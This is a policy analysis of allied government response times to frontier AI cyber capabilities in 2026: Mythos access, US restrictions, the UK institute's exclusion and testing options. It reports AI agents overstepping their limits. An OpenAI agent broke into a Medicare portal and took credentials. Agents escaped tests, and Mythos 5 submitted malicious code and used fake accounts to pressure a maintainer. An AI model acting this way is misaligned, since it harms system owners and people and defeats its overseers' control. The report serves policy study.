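| Doubling time | Growth in 60 days | Growth in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months (UK AISI, November 2025) | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7 months (UK AISI, February 2026) | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
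| 4 months (METR data with Mythos Preview) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months (hypothetical) | 2.0 times | 7.8 times |

The choice of estimate matters little for short lags but a great deal for long ones. The last row is included because the published estimates may already be out of date. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a study of Anthropic's internal data in which METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The study didn't measure time horizons, so it doesn't prove a two-month doubling. Outsiders also can't check it properly, because Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR considered most useful out of the public version.

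The measurements are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Its longest task takes 12 hours, too short to find the limits of the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress, far more than most of the lags a researcher would want to convert.

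Some also dispute whether time horizons describe real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI and Google data that models handle much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest, and that this gap is growing. The objection is strongest for messy research work, where success is hard to define. It is weaker for network intrusions, which either succeed or fail, though real defenders make those messy too. In any case, a factor of 1.4 refers to the length of tasks, not to the number of attacks or the damage they cause.

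Steady growth is a simplification, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models on Zero Energy shows. A government that took 60 days to respond could have missed anything from nothing to a great deal, depending on whether a model came out in that time. A researcher should therefore list the models released during each lag alongside the calculated factor.

The lag can also be compared with the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, UK AISI found in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones on cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Once an open model catches up, anyone can use the capability without safeguards. A 60-day lag uses up about half of a four-month head start, or more than a quarter of a seven-month one. A minister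 would probably find this comparison easier to use than a growth factor, because it shows how much time is left to prepare.

### Why the quicker state may not have the better policy

Responding quickly can do harm. A government that raised the alarm on the day of every announcement would have the shortest possible lag, but operators would soon ignore it. Britain got more new medicines than the United States in the 1960s, but its patients also suffered more from toxic ones. The Chinese database was fast, but its entries often had less detail and fewer references than the American ones. A table of lags therefore also needs to show whether later evidence supported each action and whether the government had to withdraw it. A slow state may also have waited on purpose, which can be sensible when the measure is expensive and hard to reverse.

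States also copy each other. Once two or three regulators had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the others were under pressure to follow, so the dates on which they acted do not reflect independent judgments of the aircraft. When one regulator relies on another's review, its date necessarily depends on the other's because, as Skerritt and colleagues note, the first regulator must finish its review before another can rely on it. Similarly, a European Union measure that binds 27 countries is a single decision.

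States that act in the same week may be reacting separately to the same news rather than following one another, and the documents can help show which. If a warning cites a partner's findings or repeats its wording, the state was probably following. If it appeared before the partner's findings were available, the state can't have relied on them. This evidence is far from perfect, since a government may have seen the findings early and may not want to admit whom it followed.

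The most important comparison here, between states that rely on a partner and states that test for themselves, is also the hardest. Independent testers tend to have larger budgets, more specialists and better relations with developers, all of which could make them respond faster even if they never ran a test. Developers also choose which states get access, so a relying state may be slow because it depends on a partner or because a developer refused it a model it wanted to test. Timing both states only from the day of access removes one source of unfairness but creates another, because the relying state starts with a finished report.

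A better approach is to compare changes within states. Suppose a state took 20 days to act on a model it had access to, and 50 days to act on the next model, which it had no access to. A second state had access to both and took 20 days and then 30. The first state slowed by 30 days and the second by 10, so the loss of access may account for the 20-day difference. This holds only if both states would otherwise have slowed by the same amount, and if the second state's response did not affect the first's. Among close allies it often will, because the state without access will be waiting to hear from the one that has it.

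## How long did allies take to respond to the AI threats of 2026?

The response time for Claude Mythos Preview starts from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. Few governments have published when they got the model, finished an assessment or took a protective measure, but the known dates allow a rough comparison.

### From the announcement to the joint warning

The BSI issued its 10 April warning without testing Mythos. According to dpa's *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), the agency had learned how the model worked from personal discussions with its developers. Plattner took Anthropic's claims very seriously and expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities".

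Financial regulators also moved early. *Frontier cyber AI*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, reports that by 15 April regulators in the United States and Canada had called in leading banks to ask how they would cope. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published an advisory on 15 April, according to SAPinsider, a trade publication for users of SAP software. Two days later, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its own advisory, citing Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as the reasons, and warned financial firms that merely reacting to attacks was no longer enough.

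Britain is the only ally in this comparison known to have published its own test results in April. In the United States, access to Mythos varied by agency. The NSA was already using it by 20 April, according to an Axios report relayed in *NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos despite dispute with the Pentagon* (Milan, 2026). The Trump administration had been trying to keep Anthropic out of the federal government at the time. CISA, the American cyber security agency, reportedly got full access only around 8 June, according to Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*.

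Much of Europe spent the spring asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos. In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said that European banks needed the model to protect themselves against attacks by such models (Devdiscourse's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). In early May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for a European plan against the new hacking risks. One of them, the Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis, complained that Europe was not at the table, Antena 3 reports. When Plattner told German legislators that month that she depended on British and American counterparts, her agency had been in contact with Anthropic for weeks but had still not tested Mythos.

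Several allies then got access at almost the same time. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, confirmed the same day that his government had access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Table.Media's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 2 June that the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, would also get access. The Korea Internet and Security Agency joined Glasswing on 3 June. These dates probably reflect a single decision by Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of how fast officials in Ottawa, Brussels or Seoul worked. By 22 June Washington had made Anthropic suspend access for all foreign nationals.

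On that day the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint statement, Five Eyes (2026). They thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The warning came 76 days after Anthropic's announcement and 73 days after Germany's.

In the table, the numbers in brackets are days since the announcement.

| State | Access to Mythos | Own assessment from tests | First official warning | First defensive measure | Sources |
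|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA by 20 April (13), CISA about 8 June (62) | Unknown | Private talks with banks by 15 April (8), public warning by 22 June (76) | CISA directive on faster patching, after 2 June | Milan, Gizmodo, Ashurst, SAPinsider, Five Eyes |
| United Kingdom | April or earlier | April | By 22 June (76) | Unknown | UK AISI, Five Eyes |
| Germany | None when Plattner spoke in May, later date unknown | None when Plattner spoke in May | 10 April (3) | Inspections of financial firms, announced 12 May (35) | t3n, Antena 3, Reuters |
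| European Union | Promised to ENISA by 2 June (56), start unknown | None when Plattner spoke in May | Unknown | Unknown | Table.Media, Antena 3 |
| Canada | Confirmed 2 June (56) | Unknown | Private talks with banks by 15 April (8), public warning by 22 June (76) | Unknown | Global News, Ashurst, Five Eyes |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | By 8 May (31) | Regulator's letter for company boards, 8 May (31) | SAPinsider |
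| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | By 22 May (45) | Joint request to financial institutions, 22 May (45) | SAPinsider |
| South Korea | 3 June (57) | Unknown | By 13 May (36) | Emergency measures, 13 May (36) | SAPinsider |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Central bank's deadline for banks, 30 June (84), issue date unknown | SAPinsider |
| Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | 15 April (8) | Advisory to financial firms, 17 April (10) | SAPinsider |

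Allies may have responded earlier than many of these dates. The Asian and Australian dates all come from a trade publication's summary, which may have missed earlier or less public steps. Britain's first warning would also date from April if UK AISI's test report counted as a warning.

The German measure came from BaFin, the financial regulator, which called the cyber risks from AI "growing" and "substantial" and gave the inspections to a new division, according to Reuters' *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026). Some of the Asian and Australian measures are weaker than the binding deadlines SAPinsider describes, since its list includes advisories, an open letter and a joint request. A bank will usually comply with a request from its supervisor, because the supervisor can inspect it later. Still, counting only legal orders would give longer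 lags and more unknown dates.

### Acting without access

Germany took 3 days to issue a public warning or take a measure, Singapore 8, Australia 31, South Korea 36 and Japan 45, a median of 31. All five acted before they are known to have had the model. India belongs in the same group, but its first step is undated. Including it would put the median between about 20 and 34 days. Governments therefore did not need their own access to respond within weeks.

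It is much less clear that these governments were acting on an ally's findings. The BSI's April warning relied on Anthropic's announcement and conversations with the company. The Singaporean regulator cited the models themselves. In both cases the alarm came from the developer, which had a commercial interest in being believed and filed confidentially for a stock market listing that same spring. UK AISI's results then gave allies a valuable independent reason to take the developer's claims seriously.

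British findings reached the German debate within a month. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter of 7 May in the German parliament's lobbying register, cites them as evidence that AI models can now attack company networks on their own. It also wrongly calls Mythos a specialised model. Mythos is a general-purpose model whose hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A government that thinks only specialised models are dangerous could overlook the next threat if it comes from a general-purpose one.

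Allies could act quickly mainly because the first precautions did not depend on exactly how strong the model was. The Five Eyes agencies told organisations to patch sooner, limit access to important systems, strengthen logins and rehearse their response to a breach. Taiwan's advice in mid-May, which named Mythos and GPT-5.5, included keeping recoverable backups and switching off unneeded external services. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to improve their defences.

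Some governments went further on the same second-hand evidence. Japan's financial regulator and central bank told institutions to prepare to shut down priority services if necessary to contain an attack. South Korea's National Security Council ordered emergency measures across the private, public and military sectors on 13 May, three weeks before the country joined Glasswing. Later in May, South Korea's financial regulator relaxed the rules separating financial firms' internal networks from the internet, so that qualifying firms could use cloud-based AI tools for defence. This could also make those firms easier to attack, because it opens a connection that the old rules had closed. A government would want good evidence of how much the tools help defenders before making such a choice.

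Access mattered more for finding flaws than for issuing warnings. Glasswing members could search their own systems with Mythos, while others had to wait for the resulting software fixes. Anthropic said on 2 June that members had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered highly or critically severe, though some experts thought the fear of uncontrolled hacking was overstated. Solomon had defended the restricted release in the spring, saying it gave the people protecting critical systems a head start, but Canada's own government had to wait 56 days for access.

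On 2 June, Anthropic expected other providers to make equally powerful models widely available in six to twelve months. That would give defenders a head start of roughly eight to fourteen months from 7 April, and Canada's wait used up between 13% and 23% of it. The loss may have been greater, because GPT-5.5 had already matched the April version of Mythos on UK AISI's simulated company network.

### Whether access, analysis or decisions took longest

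Where dates are available, the longest single interval was the wait for access, which lasted 56 days for Canada, 57 for South Korea and at least 56 for ENISA. Governments took their first measures without waiting for access, so earlier access would not necessarily have brought those measures forward, but it would have let governments start searching for flaws sooner.

Analysis seems to have been quick. UK AISI published its results in April, at most 23 days after the announcement, though its analysis may have taken longer if it had the model beforehand. Germany reached a first judgement in three days, without testing the model. Singapore issued a warning within eight days, so it must have reached some judgement by then.

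Decisions and implementation took most of the remaining time. In Germany, 32 days passed between the BSI's warning and BaFin's announcement, and the inspections still had to begin. Japan's authorities took 45 days to make their request and then gave institutions about a month to carry it out, for a total of roughly 75 days. The Reserve Bank of India gave banks until 30 June, day 84, to have their boards approve an analysis of the gaps in their defences and a timetable for closing them. The repairs could come later. An ally that wants to be protected sooner would probably gain more from drafting such orders in advance than from shortening a test by a week.

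Even in the United States, where the developers are based, not every agency got access quickly. CISA, which tells federal agencies what to patch, reportedly got full access after the NSA had been using the model for at least seven weeks, and about a week after Canada announced its own access. CISA had lost a third of its staff to layoffs in 2025, and the administration's dispute with Anthropic probably added to the delay.

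The Five Eyes statement came late, but its delay is harder to interpret because five governments had to agree on the text, and some had already taken steps of their own. Australia's securities regulator, for example, had written to companies six weeks earlier. Joint warnings probably carry more weight with company directors than a single agency's, which may justify some delay, but they are poorly suited to giving the first warning.

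### Whether faster action reduced harm

These dates don't show whether the faster countries were safer. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so most attackers could not use it during the period in the table. A country that did nothing until June might therefore have suffered no more attacks than Singapore.

Determining whether faster responses reduced harm would require records of what operators did after each warning and how many intrusions followed. The available figures don't cover either. For example, South Korea's science ministry set up a channel on 29 May to send information about flaws and fixes to 28,000 companies, the military and the intelligence service, but the number of companies that installed a fix would be far more informative than the number the channel reaches. Countries that responded quickly also differ from slower ones in other ways that affect harm, such as how well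 their banks were already defended.

Some AI threats may also move too fast for national responses to keep up. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. India's computer emergency team wants operators to repair critical flaws in internet-connected systems within 12 hours. If Burke's figure is a fair average, even an operator who met the Indian target would often be too late. His figure is a minister's summary and will not hold for every flaw, but it suggests that governments can't react to each new flaw in time and need to act early to get operators ready.

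### How long Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach

Governments could respond to Mythos from the day Anthropic announced it, but Australia's government learned of an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance, 12 weeks after it happened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

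The delay is usually given as 84 days, which is counted from an American date to an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, places the breach at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Counted in a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model found a way into the portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says the model reached no patient records, but nobody has independently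 confirmed this.

Experts disagree about whether this was a hack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays an analysis by The Record, a cyber security news site, which found that an upgrade in 2025 had opened the portal to guests and that the portal's own code sent queries to an address requiring no login. The agent may therefore have used access that the portal already allowed. OpenAI has since admitted that the model ran commands and took credentials, which makes an innocent explanation harder to defend. The delay was the same length whether or not this was a hack.

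| Stage, in Australian time | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirmed the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Confirmation until the prime minister's office knew | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of these 92 days. Detection took the longest, and it ended partly by chance. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its earlier training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It may have recorded the breach slightly before 12 August, which would move a few days from detection to the second stage without changing the total.

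OpenAI said it spent the 29 days between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet the emailed notice still contained an important error. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company later said the model had retrieved some. A short first message in August, marked as provisional, would have served Australia better. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

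The Australian side lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day, so almost 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with the message. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, but says Altman did not mention the incident.

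Services Australia is in a weak position to complain about slow notices. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that an official audit examined the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and found that it had known about 117 of them for 50 days or more before reporting them. OpenAI gave notice about 29 days after it became aware. The comparison is loose, because the agency was reporting personal data breaches under a legal scheme, whereas OpenAI decided for itself whether and when to tell anyone. Australia has since agreed to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

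That discretion also affected which agencies OpenAI told. It notified three about activity on their systems: the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI said the last case had fallen below its threshold for disclosure, but did not publish the threshold.

Other incidents may have gone unreported for much longer than the 83 days. In October, OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025. An incident from the start of that period would already have been about eleven months old.

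The Australian government would not have learned of the breach from any British, American or Australian evaluation of the model, because evaluators test a model on targets they choose themselves. A good test might have shown that this model looked for ways round access controls when it couldn't find an answer. That would have justified a general warning to agencies with old websites, but it could not have shown that an agent had entered a particular portal on a particular morning. Outside testers would probably never have received the model anyway, since OpenAI did not intend to release it. Australia's own AI safety institute was among the bodies that learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI's email.

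The information existed in two places, OpenAI's records of its agents' activity and the portal's own systems. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Outsiders can sometimes find traces of such activity too. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that swarms of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. It is not clear whether that activity was connected to the Medicare breach. To learn of such incidents sooner, a government needs to monitor its own servers better and require developers to report incidents to it.

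## What happens when a partner withholds its models or its findings?

An ally that relies on a partner's tests can lose them if the partner withholds its findings or prevents the ally's other partners from getting the model. The United States did some of both in 2026, starting in June.

### The American measures of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to set up a new testing system, with a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials.

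The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for access. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

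The order does not mention allied governments, either as trusted partners or as recipients of the classified assessments, so an ally can't tell whether it will get a model on day 31, on the day of public release or never. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* makes two criticisms of the system. The NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors, and the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres do the measuring, for roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, and that NIST publish the criteria. The proposal is about American infrastructure firms, but a foreign institute that wants to qualify faces the same lack of criteria.

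A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which rests on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. In July it published findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so any pause was either short or partial. Those reports don't show whether CAISI withheld findings on American models, which an ally worried about frontier AI would need more.

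On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, launched three days earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives two grounds for the directive: the technology's importance to American national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because separating foreigners from Americans would have been difficult. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) notes that the ban even covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. In the House of Lords, one member complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

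Ten days earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, so it did not affect the government's export powers. An ally that read only the order would have badly underestimated how much control Washington could exert.

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become long-term.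 By the end of the month, both companies had good reason to take a White House request seriously even when it had no legal force.

### The British episode

UK AISI seemed unaffected by such withholding. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that it was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before their release. It was testing Mythos 5 in late July.

Then Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. Its announcement said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The Financial Times reported Britain's exclusion about a week later, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, the letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit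 said Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

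On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations | Anthropic, in its announcement |
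| UK AISI lacked Mythos 5.1 in September | The institute's director, in a letter |
| The White House asked for new models to be held back | Unnamed American and British officials |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Nobody on the record |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph; Narayan confirmed continued access |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The institute's director and the Cabinet Office |
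| UK AISI later received Mythos 5.1 | Nobody |

The link between the White House request and Mythos 5.1 is plausible but unproven. Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to partners at home and abroad, so Washington had some say. But the date of the request is unknown, and Anthropic may have made its decision before the request.

British testers also kept access to some new models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in about the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without them. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, UK AISI published its finding that Astra, in simulations, carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. De Zoete argued in his letter, which Mint quotes, that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability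 jumps". His argument is reasonable for general capability, since leading models tend to reach similar levels within months of each other. It is weaker for behaviour, because how readily Astra attacks outsiders is weak evidence of whether Mythos 5.1 would.

Britain went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, counting from the model's launch to the reported reversal. The wait may have been longer, because the reversal allowed Britain to receive models but did not itself deliver one. The 17 days between the two press reports, from 24 September to 11 October, measure only the timing of the news coverage.

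It is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 ever arrived. Narayan did not list all the models under test on 12 October. He named Gemini 4 Argon, but that is a Google model, and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, UK AISI (2026) analysed the behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos 5, not 5.1, using tests from July. The institute's 1 December results on the Zero Energy network covered only OpenAI models, though it plans to test other companies' models too, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). None of this proves that the institute lacks Mythos 5.1, because the British government refuses to give a "running commentary" on which models it is testing, as Narayan told Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the model had still not arrived by 1 December, the wait had reached 91 days.

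UK AISI still had early access to OpenAI's models after the reversal. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026). But other allies had to wait for the results, which UK AISI published about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. Even a willing partner's findings may therefore reach the public after the model does.

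Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on someone else's technology, though he was very confident that it would be able to test the latest models. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent AI summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Few allies have a monarch who can help arrange such contact, or an institute that the developers already find useful, so a smaller country in the same position would probably have waited longer.

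### Why Washington wants to test first

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. This is reasonable, because anyone with such a model can use it to look for flaws, and each additional holder adds to the risk of a leak. A short head start for the developer's host country also does its allies little harm if it leads to repairs in software that everyone uses. The June order set up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and distribute the fixes.

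The same official said that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Britain's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict him, but Washington may have tested all three first and then given the British access before release. Neither government has published the order of the tests, so the policy may have stayed the same while the British wait for access grew longer.

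The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. A government concerned about attacks will want to inspect each model before it spreads. It may also want to protect its lead in a strategic asset, but allies have less reason to accept a delay for that purpose. The official's stated reason fits the concern about attacks, but an ally cannot check which motive decided a particular case.

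Washington could also have cited the British institute's safety record, though no American official is known to have done so. In July, during a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol over four days, but found no resulting harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. This supports requiring any tester to contain its tests properly, but it is a poor reason to prefer American testers, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had escaped from American tests too.

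British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, in the Financial Times's words, and a future in which only Washington reviews frontier models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, which organisations on both the left and the right were asking for. According to the regulatory news service MLex, the British Parliament's science and technology committee concluded from the American restrictions that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies. The head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute told MLex that Washington's influence over releases had caused unease among the leading national institutes.

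These fears concern public evidence as well as prestige. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while CAISI's funding for the year is about $10 million. The two figures may cover different periods, and the NSA has far larger resources of its own. Still, if an American review replaced the British one, the public evidence would come from CAISI, a much smaller body that officials had reportedly told to stop publishing, and the rest would be secret.

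How much an ally loses from waiting depends mainly on who can use the model in the meantime. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so most of Britain's adversaries couldn't use it either unless they stole it. British defenders lost a valuable chance to search their systems with it, but they did not face many attackers using a model that British testers had never seen.

Withholding a model from a partner is much harder to defend once the model is public. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the White House request as covering these models. If so, the request could at most have kept the British from testing them before release, and customers had them two days before Politico's report. Kelly's interpretation may be too specific, because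 other accounts of the same report mention only new models in general.

### Australia's connection to the United States

In October Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), told a parliamentary inquiry that her agency had access to "the most advanced frontier models available" and that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". ASD is Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and one of the United States' closest intelligence partners.

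Australia had access but no control over whether it would continue, according to the testimony reported by Information Age. A damaged cable, a company's decision or an American order could end that access. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, said the military could not work with technology based abroad, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

Bradshaw also said ASD was learning about abnormal behaviour by AI agents largely from the media and from voluntary conversations. So access to a model did not bring access to what its developer knew about it. According to Rozen, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could help allies considerably, but only if Washington shared them.

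### Testing after release

A government whose partner refuses to help can wait for a model's release and then test the version customers use. UK AISI already tests models after deployment as well as before, and it had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The public version of a model has its safeguards on, so testers can use it to study what ordinary criminals could do, but not what people who steal the model or have privileged access to it could do. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that attempt, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack.

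The Zero Energy results show why developers' cooperation is valuable. Help Net Security reports that, with safeguards disabled, the median successful run cost $168 in tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower figure, a dozen runs would cost about $2,000. Once a government has a test like this, running it is cheap, and the hard part is obtaining a version of the model that will attempt the task.

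Waiting for release also leaves less time to prepare warnings. A government that tests a model in advance can warn network operators on the day it comes out, while one that starts testing that day must either warn them late or warn them without evidence. Some models are never released to the general public. Mythos 5.1 went only to selected organisations, so the British had no public version to test instead.

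Foreign institutes can test a model after its release without special permission, but the developer's government can still withdraw it. An institute could have tested Fable 5 through an ordinary account once it was on public sale, but the June suspension would have ended that access three days after the launch.

### Testing open-weight models

Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. Its testers can remove the model's safeguards, repeat tests as often as they like and keep the questions secret from the developer. But the best open models are behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

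Suppose a government could learn about Mythos 5.1 only from open models. If the gap between open and closed models stayed the same, an open model of similar cyber ability would appear between the start of January and the start of April 2027. The wait would be three to five times as long as the 40 days between the launch and the reported British reversal. Meanwhile, the length of cyber tasks that closed models can complete would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 if it doubled every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February.

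How much this delay matters depends on the attacker. Criminals without privileged access can't use an open model's full capability until it is released, and the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release. Testing open models is therefore reasonably timely against criminals, although it leaves little or no time to patch before they have the model. It comes months too late against a foreign state that has stolen a closed model or has a better one of its own.

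Studying an open model also can't show how a particular closed model behaves. Mythos 5 tried to bully a software maintainer in a certain set-up, but a Chinese model with the same scores might never do that, or might do something worse.

Allies also depend on access to closed models to measure how far open models lag behind them. UK AISI could measure this gap because it had tested both. A country that had tested only open models could see them improve from month to month, but it could not measure for itself how far ahead the frontier was. It could use Britain's four-to-seven-month figure for a while, but the gap shrank within a year, so the figure would soon need updating. If Britain lost access for a long time, it would also find the figure harder to update.

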